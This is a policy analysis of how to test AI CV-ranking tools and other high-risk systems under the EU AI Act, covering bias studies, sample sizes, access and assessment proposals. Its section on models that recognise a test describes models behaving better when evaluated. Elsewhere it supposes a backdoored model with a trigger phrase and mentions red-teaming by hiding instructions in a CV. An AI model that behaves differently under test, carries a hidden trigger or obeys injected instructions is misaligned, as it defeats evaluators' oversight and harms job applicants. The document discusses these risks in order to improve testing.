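Suppose 200 ranking tools use the same language model, and testing the model or any one tool costs €30,000. Testing every tool would cost €6 million, but all 200 software companies could learn what to look for in their own products from a single test of the model.

Shared models can also cause a harm that no test of a single tool would show, since an applicant rejected by one tool may be rejected by the others too. For each candidate in a pair, Bone and colleagues checked whether at least nine of their ten models preferred the other candidate. This happened to 5.6% of candidates with the models before post-training and to 17.3% afterwards. It would have happened to about 1% if each model had chosen independently at random, and to 50% if the models had always agreed.

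Bone and colleagues attribute most of that increase to the models' growing agreement about who was better qualified, which need not be unfair. But the rate was 20.1% for the older candidates and 14.5% for the younger ones, a difference they attribute to age bias. They conclude that testing models one at a time is not enough, and want regulators to run standardised audits to check whether different firms' tools have the same biases. The models they tested were fairly small, however, and chose between short profiles instead of full CVs, so we cannot infer from these figures how many real applicants would be rejected by every employer.

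Some biases recur across settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting, as many models had in English-language studies, and that telling them to be fair did not remove the preference. Other results are less stable. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, describes a study of 30,384 evaluations that found almost no effect of race or gender when the CVs were otherwise identical, but small effects for some combinations of model and context. The review concludes that none of the studies it compares is "a portable fairness certificate". Bias found in a model is therefore a good reason to examine the tools built on it, though finding none doesn't justify skipping that examination.

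### What the rest of the system does to the result

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides a recruitment tool into five stages. The tool extracts information from the CV and the job description, converts it into numbers that a computer can compare, scores the match and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then makes the final decision. An evaluator who sends clean text to the language model tests only some of these stages. If the extraction software scrambles CVs with two columns, the model may score perfectly in the laboratory while the tool rejects good applicants because of the layout of their CVs.

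Later stages can also repair a fault. The review of recruitment research mentions a LinkedIn search tool that re-orders candidates so that the mix of people near the top is closer to a chosen target. A tool like this could produce a balanced shortlist from biased scores.

The instructions to the model are also part of the system and can greatly change its behaviour. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple hiring tests in which leading models showed little bias once the instructions warned against it. They kept the warnings but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The software company might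 write such instructions, so a model could pass a test with plain instructions and still discriminate inside the tool.

The same study also provides one of the better arguments for examining the model itself. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for biased decisions, so reading it would not have exposed the problem. Karvonen and Marks then located the internal signals that corresponded to race and gender and neutralised them while the models ran, which requires access to the models' internals. This usually reduced the gap to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%.

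How a tester sets up a model can affect its abilities as much as it affects its biases. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

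ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about the previous version, explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one. ARC Prize considers both results valid. The first measures how models compare under identical conditions, and the second measures how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. Puzzle games are very different from recruitment, but the case shows that a model may not have a single score.

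A company can also use this uncertainty to dispute an unwelcome result. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. About 14% of their answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, as were about a third of those from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Anthropic's objection was reasonable in principle, but only a test of the finished product could show whether the choice of interface affected the results.

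The last component of the system is the people who use it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Testing the software alone on stored images could not have established this, because radiologists might have ignored its correct warnings or trusted its wrong ones.

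Even this trial did not find a statistically significant difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings, which were 12% less common in the AI group. A trial of this size also takes years and would not be feasible for most products. For a recruitment tool, a smaller experiment could give recruiters the same applications with and without the tool's ranking and compare whom they invite.

The table shows which test would reveal some possible faults in the ranking tool.

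| Fault | Test of the language model | Test of the finished tool |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores older applicants lower | Reveals it, if the instructions resemble the real ones | Reveals it, if the fault affects the scores or the shortlist |
| The extraction software scrambles two-column CVs | Misses it | Reveals it, if the test CVs include this layout |
| The cut-off turns a small gap in scores into lost interviews | Misses it | Reveals it |
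| Recruiters overrule the tool more often for men | Misses it | Reveals it only if recruiters take part |
| Other tools probably have the same fault | Reveals it, if they use the same model in a similar way | Misses it |

A tester therefore needs the actual product to measure how biased it is. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses a method for finding decisions that an applicant's background changed. In discussing its own results, it says that only a study with access to a vendor's scoring could measure how biased that vendor's system is.

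### How many tests are enough?

A test can also miss a fault because it includes too few cases. Suppose an evaluator uploads 300 CVs to the ranking tool and it misreads none of them. If the tool misread 1% of all CVs, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the tool would still misread about 50 CVs for an employer with 5,000 applicants. In general, *n* independent tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so the evaluator would need about 3,000 clean results to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

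The tests must also be independent. If the evaluator made the 300 CVs from ten templates, and the tool's failures depend on the template, the evaluator has effectively run only ten tests. Even if the tool passes all ten, it could still fail on as many as 26% of templates.

Finding a difference between groups takes more data. Suppose the tool invites 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women. The ratio between these rates is 0.8, exactly the level below which the American rule of thumb suggests possible discrimination. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs this many applicants in each group:

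*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.20 − 0.16)²

= 7.84 × 0.2944 / 0.0016 ≈ 1,440

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference. With 300 applicants per job, half of them women, the employer would have to fill about ten jobs to collect enough data. Comparing many groups at once creates the opposite problem, false alarms. An evaluator who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the tool treats everyone alike.

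Paired CVs need a far smaller sample, because the CVs in each pair differ only in the detail being tested. Suppose mentioning parental leave loses the candidate an interview in 5% of pairs and gains one in 1%. The net loss is again four percentage points, but about 290 pairs would be enough to detect it. Such tests can also take little computing time. Bone and colleagues put 121,600 questions to each model, and their final run took roughly 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

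Running more tests makes the results more precise, but it does not make the tests more realistic. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested JEV, a specialised screening model, with 572 CVs and 11 job descriptions, all in English, and found small biases, mainly in response to names. It warns that such results do not certify any model as fair for hiring, and recommends that users run audits on real applicants' data and repeat them after each update. An evaluator could sensibly start with thousands of cheap artificial CVs to find possible faults, then use real applications to find out which faults matter. The evaluator would still have to decide which groups and errors to measure, which is partly a value judgement.

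### When a result goes out of date

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports paired-CV tests on 14 language models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each model. Racial and gender bias reversed direction between generations of models. A software company that had corrected its tool for an old model's bias could therefore make the bias worse by switching to a new model.

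The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. *Update Opacity* (2026) interprets the definition in Article 3(23) to mean that a change of intended purpose is enough by itself, for example if the software company starts selling its ranking tool for choosing which employees to dismiss. An unplanned switch to another language model counts only if it affects compliance. The company can usually find that out only by testing, although the definition does not mention tests. Recital 128 sets a lower threshold, under which a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system, should lead to a new assessment.

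The Act also does not define how large an effect must be, since Article 3(23) contains no numerical threshold. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example report on a medical model after fine-tuning (extra training for a narrower task). The share of cases in which the model recommended urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. Any hospital would probably want to know about this drop, but without a threshold it can serve only as evidence.

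A provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by planning for changes. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) compares planned changes under the Act with the change plans that the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise together with a medical device. These plans set acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer can install an update that meets the criteria without a new application, and the agency recommends that it record a failed update but not install it. The software company could write a similar rule into its technical documentation, such as adopting a new version of the language model only if the gap across 290 paired CVs stays below two percentage points. The Act permits this kind of plan but does not require one that includes failure rates.

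Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that three things must stay the same for a changed system to count as the same one: its purpose, the requirements that define its proper functioning, and the measured level at which it meets them. In one example, an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients in an emergency department. The maker of the triage software retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints and explanations. The software is as accurate as before, and its maker insists that nothing essential has changed. On Ferrario's account, it is probably a different system because it has to meet different requirements, unless the maker had planned the changes.

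The account also applies to two products on sale at the same time. Ferrario notes that the Act has no test for whether two stand-alone high-risk systems are the same. If two companies sell the same ranking tool under different names, an authority that finds a fault in one has to decide whether the finding applies to the other. Ferrario would let evidence about one count for the other if the two match in purpose, requirements and measured performance.

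This is useful guidance on what to compare, but it saves less testing than it might seem to, because nobody can know whether a new version performs as well as the old one without measuring it. A short comparison may be enough, though. Ferrario also suggests combining accuracy, fairness, safety and other qualities into one overall level, so that a temporary decline in one could be tolerable if the others stay high. That fits the Act poorly because its requirements apply separately, so higher accuracy does not excuse, for example, a new bias against parents.

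Test results can become outdated even when the system hasn't changed. When the outbreak brought in older patients, the triage software's test results no longer described the people it was sorting. Article 3(23) covers only changes to the system, so a new population does not trigger a new assessment. The provider has to catch the problem through monitoring after sale, as it would if a ranking tool that had worked well for office jobs began receiving applications from nurses.

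AI agents carry out many steps with little human involvement, and their behaviour can drift as they accumulate memories and react to feedback. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the boundary between anticipated adaptation and substantial modification as a particular problem for these systems. It concludes that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A single test of the model or the whole agent before sale would not solve this.

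### Models that recognise a test

Some of the most advanced models behave as if they can tell a test from ordinary use. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports on the model's safety tests, describes increased signs of this. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the result overstates how well it will behave in a product. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

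A model could recognise a bias test and behave differently, since a pair of CVs that differ only in a name is an obvious sign of one. This might help explain why the models in Karvonen and Marks's study looked fair in simple tests but not in realistic ones. But their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the added company details changed the scores. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator could hide paired CVs among ordinary applications, submit them weeks apart through a normal customer's account, and compare the results with those of an open test. The finished tool suits this experiment better than the bare model because it already supplies realistic instructions and surroundings.

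The problem hardly arises for simpler classifiers. The face-matching network in the stadium software receives two photographs and returns a similarity score. Its input includes no instructions or conversation that could indicate a test. The evaluator should still use unpublished photographs, just as a test of the ranking tool needs new CVs. Results can also mislead if the test photographs are sharper and better lit than those taken at a stadium gate.

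### Where each kind of test helps most

An evaluator learns most from testing a model when the rest of the system applies a simple, known rule to the model's output. The stadium software, for example, alerts a steward when the similarity of two faces exceeds a threshold. An evaluator who has run ten million pairs of photographs through the network can calculate the false match rate at any threshold the stadium might choose, separately for women and men or for lighter and darker skin. If several products use the same network, most of this evidence applies to all of them, and each would need only a shorter test with its own cameras and lighting.

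For the ranking tool and other products built on general-purpose language models, testing the model is better at finding faults than at proving there are none. It would be most useful for the few models that many high-risk products share, especially if someone repeats it for every new version. The finished tools still need their own tests, because their instructions, text extraction and cut-offs can create a bias that did not appear in the model's tests, or remove one that did.

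System testing matters most when professionals act on the output, as in cancer screening and emergency triage, and the tests should then include those professionals. It matters just as much for agents, because their behaviour depends on the other software they can use and may change over time. A bank that builds a small credit-scoring model for its own use would gain little from testing the model and the system separately, since the model's score is nearly the whole system.

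An authority that can afford only one test of the ranking tool should test the finished product, because the product's rankings determine who gets an interview. Testing the language model is worth paying for if the first test finds a bias that the software company cannot explain, or if many other tools depend on the same model.

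## Proposals to add model evaluation, and who could carry it out

The European Commission could make outside assessment compulsory for the CV-ranking tool without a new law. It could also write test methods into EU specifications and set up public test laboratories. The main obstacles are practical. Europe has few assessors qualified for this work, most of the standards they would apply are unfinished, and the company that sells the tool may have no right to open someone else's language model to inspection.

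### What an evaluator can find with each kind of access

An evaluator's access to the product limits what a test can reveal. Casper and colleagues, whom Burnat and Davidson cite, distinguish three kinds of access: querying a model, inspecting its internal computations and weights, and seeing the data and records behind it.

With queries alone, an evaluator can measure error rates, compare paired CVs and try out hidden instructions. The amount of detail in the tool's answers makes a large difference. Suppose that mentioning parental leave costs an applicant two points on average, and that the difference between the CVs in a pair has a standard deviation of six points. If the evaluator can see the scores, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the deduction, at the usual 5% significance level, is

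(1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² / 2² ≈ 71.

If the tool shows only a shortlist, a pair is informative only when the deduction moves one of its CVs across the cut-off, so the evaluator usually needs many more pairs.

Querying a model is a poor way to find faults that rarely appear. Suppose someone has tampered with the model so that any CV containing a particular three-word phrase ranks first. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such phrases, and trying them all at 100,000 queries a day would take about 27,000 years.

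An evaluator who has the weights can compute which words raise a score most and search from there, but may still miss a phrase that raises it. The evaluator can also retrain a copy of the model slightly to check whether a behaviour the supplier suppressed comes back, or trace a bias to particular signals inside the model, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. Few people have the skills for this work, and the results need careful interpretation, because a signal for sex inside the model does not prove that the tool treats women worse.

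With data and development records, an evaluator can find mistakes in how the provider worked. For example, they could discover that some test CVs had also been in the training data, which would inflate the accuracy figure, or that the company ran its bias test 20 times and put the best result in the file. Neither querying the model nor inspecting its weights would reliably expose these problems. The records can also show design choices like Epic's use of antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis.

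The main objection to deeper access is that it endangers trade secrets. This objection is weak for queries, because a tester who subscribes to the ranking tool sees only what every customer sees. It also doesn't apply if the software company uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download. For a closed model, the weights may be the supplier's most valuable property, and a leak could not be undone. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators, bound by legal duties of confidentiality, could work on the supplier's premises or use an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the weights.

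Evaluators also need to keep their test CVs confidential, because a supplier that sees the CVs can train its model to do well on the test. An access agreement therefore has to protect the evaluator's test as well as the supplier's model.

### What a test programme would contain

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, turn the law into a list of things an assessor could check. They sort the obligations for high-risk systems under eleven headings, such as human oversight and record-keeping, and break each into smaller requirements with matching verification activities. They call an activity a "control" if it examines procedures, documents or safeguards, and a "test" if it measures how the system behaves. They also note whether each activity concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

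By a count of their tables, 53 of the 66 activities are controls and 13 are tests. Six of the tests concern the final product and four the model. Only one, which compares a model's stated confidence with its actual performance, is about the model alone. These counts do not measure effort, since one thorough attempt to break a system can take longer than a dozen document checks. But a model evaluation would still cover only a small part of what the Act requires.

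The table applies some of these tests to the ranking tool and adds the access that an outsider would need.

| Test | Example for the ranking tool | Access an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Upload thousands of CVs at once, including very long and badly scanned ones | Queries to the finished tool |
| Fault injection | Cut the connection to the language model halfway through a batch and check what happens to the remaining applicants | The provider's test environment |
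| Red teaming (simulated attacks) | Hide instructions to the model in a CV | Queries to the finished tool |
| Calibration | Check whether about 80% of the applicants whom the model rates as 80% likely to be suitable really are | Queries that return the model's confidence, plus reliable judgements of suitability |
| Bias detection in data | Look for groups that are missing from the training and test CVs | Data |
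| Fairness metrics | Compare invitation rates for women and men | Queries, or records of real applications |
| Explanation of single results | Find out which parts of a CV lowered its score | Queries for approximate methods; internal computations for some others |
| Drift detection | Compare this year's applications with those on which the provider tested the tool | Records of use |

A regulator could not adopt the mapping as a test programme as it stands. Several of its "tests" only require the assessor to check whether testing has been done. For red teaming, the assessor must "examine whether adversarial testing is conducted", and could do so by reading the provider's report. The tables contain no sample sizes or pass marks, and Buscemi and colleagues do not present them as exhaustive. They are trying out the mapping with the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania, on a system that detects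 cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Because Scania is cooperating, the trial cannot show how the checks would work with a reluctant company.

### Outside assessment for more uses

Berendt and colleagues want the German government to press for a delegated act under Article 43(6), which is a rule the Commission adopts using a power the legislators have given it. The rule would require a third-party audit before sale for systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including the ranking tool. Elsewhere in the paper, they ask for such audits only where internal assessment is insufficient. The narrower version fits the Act better, because the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm before it uses this power.

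That condition creates a timing problem, because providers of Annex III systems do not have to complete an internal assessment until December 2027. Before 2028, there will be little direct evidence of how well these assessments work. Article 43(6) does not specify what evidence the Commission needs, so it could rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as the independent tests of Epic's models. But opponents could reasonably ask it to wait.

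The Commission may keep its power even if it waits. Under Article 97, as amended in July 2026, the power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke the power, or block a delegated act within three months, a period they can extend to six.

The immediate effect on testing could be modest. A notified body would examine the ranking tool's file, but under Annex VII it has to run its own tests only if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. The Commission may apply the whole annex or "parts thereof", so it could leave out the audit of the quality management system to save small companies money. The annex would have to be changed to guarantee an outside test.

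A further delegated act would probably be necessary before anyone could do the work. The designation codes in Annex XIV cover biometric systems but no other Annex III systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or credit scoring. The Commission can add codes under Article 30(2).

Berendt and colleagues use "third party" broadly to include academics, journalists and affected communities as well as accredited assessment bodies, as long as they are independent of the company under audit. Under Annex VII, only a notified body could issue the certificate (or, for systems meant for the police and some other public bodies, a market surveillance authority). The other third parties could still improve the tests. For example, an organisation of working parents might point out that applicants describe the same leave in many ways, and that a test should cover all of them.

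The paper also recommends repeated audits after sale, like vehicle inspections, and a central register of audit results open to authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the public. Hospitals, employers and applicants rarely see the evidence, and a register would help with this in a way that more testing alone would not. Even without new audits, a similar register could hold the test reports that providers already have to write.

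Under this proposal, the provider would pay for the assessment. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this contractual relationship because it makes assessors depend on the companies they assess. National accreditation bodies check whether assessors are competent and impartial, but assessors would still want to keep their customers.

Article 75(1e) of the Act contains a partial remedy for the few systems whose pre-sale assessment falls to the AI Office. The provider still pays, but the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. If an authority assigned assessors to recruitment tools in the same way, assessors could no longer attract customers by being lenient. This would probably require amending the Act, because Article 43(1) lets providers choose their notified body.

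### Adding tests to the existing procedures

Article 43(5), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission amend the assessment procedures only by updating Annexes VI and VII "in light of technical progress". The Commission could, for instance, require notified bodies always to run the stadium software on photographs that its provider has never seen. For the ranking tool, it could require the software company to check the results of paired-CV tests before signing the declaration of conformity.

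The Commission could hardly use Article 43(5) to bring an outside tester into Annex VI. Article 43(2) defines internal control as a procedure without a notified body, and a change to the annex cannot override the article. Delegated acts can also change only the non-essential elements of an EU law, so a company could argue that an unconditional duty to hand over a model's weights is a political choice rather than a technical update. The company could add that legislators revised Article 43 in July 2026 and still kept access to weights as a last resort.

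A rule about test methods would be easier to defend. If researchers develop a better way to detect bias in face recognition, requiring assessors to use it is an update in the ordinary sense. Article 43(5) is therefore better suited to improving tests the Act already provides for than to changing who runs them. Point 4.4 of Annex VII also applies to medical devices and other Section A products that undergo third-party assessment, so changing it would affect them too. The provider would bear the cost in every case.

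### Standards, common specifications and benchmarks

Harmonised standards could specify how to test an AI system and what result is good enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists separate drafts on risk management, accuracy and robustness, bias, datasets, and cybersecurity, and one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight together. Supporting standards cover how to evaluate software that processes language or images.

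The standards are also late. In early 2026, the draft on quality management had completed its public consultation, but the other main drafts were still confidential working documents. The European standards organisations aimed to finish by the end of 2026. To save time, they let six of the most delayed drafts go straight to publication after a positive vote at the consultation stage. By October, only the standard on quality management had been published. It covers a company's procedures, so it gives the maker of the ranking tool no method for measuring bias.

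Even with a complete set of standards, the software company would run the prescribed tests itself, without an outside tester. The standards would reduce outside scrutiny of the stadium software, because a biometric provider that fully applies them no longer needs a notified body. A legislator who wants both better tests and independent testers has to combine standards with another proposal.

The Commission can write common specifications under Article 41 if the standards organisations miss their deadline and it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period. It can also do so if their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission adopts these specifications by implementing act, a procedure in which a committee of member states votes. Providers may depart from a common specification only if they can justify that their own solution is at least equivalent.

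A specification for recruitment could require a paired-CV test of a minimum size and publication of the results, without imposing one limit on every employer. Courts would then decide whether a particular employer can justify any difference in the results. Berendt and colleagues also want Germany to use its seat on the European Artificial Intelligence Board to promote specifications that recommend third-party audits. That recommendation would have limited legal effect, because Article 43 determines who assesses a system.

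Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as measurement institutes. A published benchmark soon loses its value if companies can tune their products to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology avoids this in its face recognition evaluations. Developers submit their software, and the institute runs it on images the developers cannot see and publishes the error rates.

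An EU laboratory could do the same for the face-matching network in the stadium software. It would evaluate the model independently, using only queries, and the company would not have to reveal its weights to a private assessor. Participation would be voluntary under the current Act, though buyers could insist on it. The laboratory would also have to confirm that the network a company submits is the one it sells.

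### Evaluating a shared model once

If 200 companies shared the cost of a €30,000 evaluation of the language model behind their recruitment tools, each would pay €150 but would still have to test its own tools.

The Digital Omnibus strengthened the legal basis for this kind of cooperation by adding AI models to the components for which Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on information and technical access. That provision leaves the details to the contract, and a small software company has little bargaining power against a large AI company. The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary template terms, which could include a standard evaluation report and a right to test each new version of a model before it replaces the old one.

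The new wording of Article 25(2) is more specific, but it applies to a different situation. If a company takes a general chatbot and sells it for ranking applicants, the chatbot's original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system.

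Article 25(4) contains no such exception. But a supplier that fears a fine could still forbid high-risk uses in its licence, which would leave makers of recruitment tools with fewer models to choose from. The duty also seems to cover general-purpose models released under open-source licences. The company that released such a model may not know which software companies downloaded it, so it is hard to see how it could sign a written agreement with each of them.

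A reusable report would have to identify the exact version of the model and describe the instructions, test data and settings that the evaluator used, so that the software company could judge whether the results apply to its tool. The company could then include the report in its technical documentation, but it would remain responsible for the tool's compliance. No provision gives such a report a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard could specify when a provider may rely on such a report.

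The supplier would probably choose and pay the evaluator, and it would have more to lose from a bad result than the maker of a single tool, because the result could put off 200 customers at once. The customers could reduce this conflict of interest by appointing the evaluator jointly. An evaluator could do a basic evaluation by querying the model, but only the supplier can offer access to a closed model's weights and training records.

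The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, already asks companies to have independent outside evaluators test the most capable models, those that pose systemic risk. It allows exceptions, for example if a company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Berendt and colleagues, citing the think tank The Future Society, see the debate on the code as further support for external assessment by default.

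These evaluators look for dangers such as a model helping someone build weapons, and normally have no reason to test how it ranks CVs. But they already have access to the model and staff who can test it, so adding a few thousand paired CVs to their tests could cost much less than a separate evaluation. The code does not require this, so suppliers and their customers would have to agree on it.

### Public tests before and after sale

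Market surveillance authorities can already buy an AI system and test it, but many lack a laboratory. Article 84, which the European Commission reproduces online as *Article 84*, requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". The structure's tasks come from the EU's market surveillance law and include testing products for authorities and developing new test methods. It must also give independent technical advice on request. According to the recital included in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's annotated copy, *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*, the purpose is to support enforcement and strengthen member states' capacities.

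With such a laboratory, a small country would not need its own specialists in face recognition and language models. An authority could subscribe to the ranking tool and ask the laboratory to design the paired CVs. If the results looked bad, the authority could use its powers to demand documents and data. Because a public authority would commission the test, the laboratory would not depend on the provider for work.

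Taxpayers would pay for the testing at first, but EU market surveillance law lets member states allow their authorities to recover costs, including testing costs, from companies whose products break the rules. The EU gave the AI Office the same right for the systems it supervises.

Testing a sample of systems is much cheaper than testing them all, but it leaves the rest unchecked. If 1,000 high-risk recruitment systems were on the market and one test cost €30,000, testing every system would cost €30 million.

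| Approach | Tests | Cost | Chance that a given system is tested at least once in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every system before sale | 1,000 | €30 million, once | 100% |
| Test a random 20% each year | 200 a year | €6 million a year | 59% |
| Test a random 5% each year | 50 a year | €1.5 million a year | 19% |

Authorities could improve these odds by testing the systems that affect the most people. If ten tools handled half of all applications, testing those ten every year would cost €300,000. But testing after sale cannot help applicants whom a faulty tool has already rejected, and it needs a regular budget.

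Companies that want help before selling an AI system can apply to a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which they develop and test the system under an authority's supervision. The Digital Omnibus requires each member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. It also allows the AI Office to open one for the systems it supervises, with priority for small and medium-sized companies. A provider can use the sandbox's written report as evidence in its conformity assessment. A sandbox would give the maker of the ranking tool access to public expertise, but it cannot replace compulsory tests, because applying is voluntary and a company that wants to hide a problem can choose not to.

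### Amending the Act or the wider framework

Only new legislation could make independent model evaluation a general condition of sale. An amendment could also require authorities to test a minimum number of AI systems each year, as EU law does for cars, or give them an explicit right to inspect a model's weights.

The EU can change the Act quickly. The Commission proposed the recent amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and it became law the following July. But its main purpose was simplification, and it postponed the high-risk rules. A proposal for compulsory model tests would add requirements, so it would probably meet more resistance. It would also raise questions that the delegated acts can avoid, such as whether a company may sell a tool when its model's supplier refuses to cooperate with the evaluator.

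A revision of the New Legislative Framework, the template for most EU product law, could have a wider effect. The Commission included one in its 2026 work programme. In an article accepted in March 2026 and published in July, Jacobs and colleagues reported that a public consultation was still under way and that the Commission had not published a specific proposal.

Such a revision would change assessments slowly. A new module for software with a compulsory model test would have no effect until legislators wrote it into individual laws, and they could alter it when they did. Changes to the regulation on accreditation would apply immediately, but they would mainly affect who supervises the assessors.

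### Who could do the testing?

Notified bodies are the obvious candidates to carry out tests before sale. *Article 35* (European Commission) requires the Commission to give each body a number and publish an up-to-date list. As of April 2026, member states had reportedly not yet designated any under the AI Act. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned six months earlier that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" AI regulation.

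The Digital Omnibus therefore made designation easier. Bodies that already work under sector laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply, and a body that works under several of these laws needs to apply only once. Where the sector law provides for it, a body can also use a single application to be designated under both that law and the AI Act. These measures help with medical devices and lifts but not with recruitment software, which no existing notified body has to assess.

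To estimate roughly how many assessors that would take, suppose there are 1,000 recruitment systems, one assessment with tests takes 20 working days, and an assessor works 200 days a year. Each assessor could then handle ten systems a year, so the EU would need 100 assessors if every provider needed a certificate within the same year. After that, renewing the certificates every four years would take only 25 assessors, plus those who review major changes between renewals.

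The shortage would therefore be worst at the start. The Commission could announce the requirement several years ahead, giving notified bodies a reason to train staff, and apply it first to the most widely used tools. Extending outside assessment to all the other Annex III uses at the same time would be much harder.

National authorities differ greatly in structure. An overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, updated in June 2026, contrasts Cyprus and Finland. In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications is responsible for both designating notified bodies and supervising products on the market. Finland has divided the work among several authorities. An authority that already supervises workplaces may understand recruitment well but employ nobody who can test a language model. A central authority can gather such specialists more easily but may know less about recruitment.

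In 2021, the Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff for supervision. At 20 working days per test, testing 50 recruitment systems a year would occupy five people across the EU. That is realistic if countries share a laboratory and divide the systems among themselves, but it would be much harder if each country tested every product sold on its market.

The AI Office has to supervise general-purpose models and the AI systems newly assigned to it. In July 2026 the European Union added a rule that the office must receive adequate resources, and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither sets a number, and both leave the decision to the annual budget. The office can appoint outside experts for particular cases, but its own staff must still be able to judge the quality of those experts' tests.

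Of the proposals in the table, sampling after sale needs the least legal change and the fewest testers. An amendment could achieve the most but would take the longest to agree.

| Proposal | What is tested, and by whom | Access | When | Who pays | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend third-party assessment to more Annex III uses | The system, by a notified body if the provider's tests do not satisfy it | Documents, relevant data and queries; weights as a last resort | Before sale; optional tests during later audits | Provider | Delegated act under Article 43(6), probably with a new designation code |
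| Add tests to Annexes VI and VII | The system or its model, by the provider (Annex VI) or a notified body (Annex VII) | As the amended annex specifies | Before sale | Provider | Delegated act under Article 43(5), limited to technical updates |
| Set test methods in standards or common specifications | The system, usually by the provider | The provider's own access | Before sale and after changes | Provider | Citation of a standard in the Official Journal, or an implementing act |
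| Run a benchmark with hidden data | The model or system, by a public laboratory | Queries | Whenever a company submits its product | Public budget or fees | None if voluntary |
| Evaluate a shared model once | The model, by its supplier or an outside evaluator | Queries; weights and records if the supplier agrees | For each new version | Supplier, or its customers jointly | None for a contract; a standard or amendment to give the result legal weight |
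| Test samples after sale | The finished system, by an authority or an EU testing structure | Queries first, then documents and data | After sale | Public budget, with costs recoverable from companies that break the rules | None for the tests; the Commission must designate the structure |
| Amend the Act | The model, the system or both, by whomever the legislators choose | Potentially everything, including weights | Before or after sale | As the legislators decide | New EU legislation |
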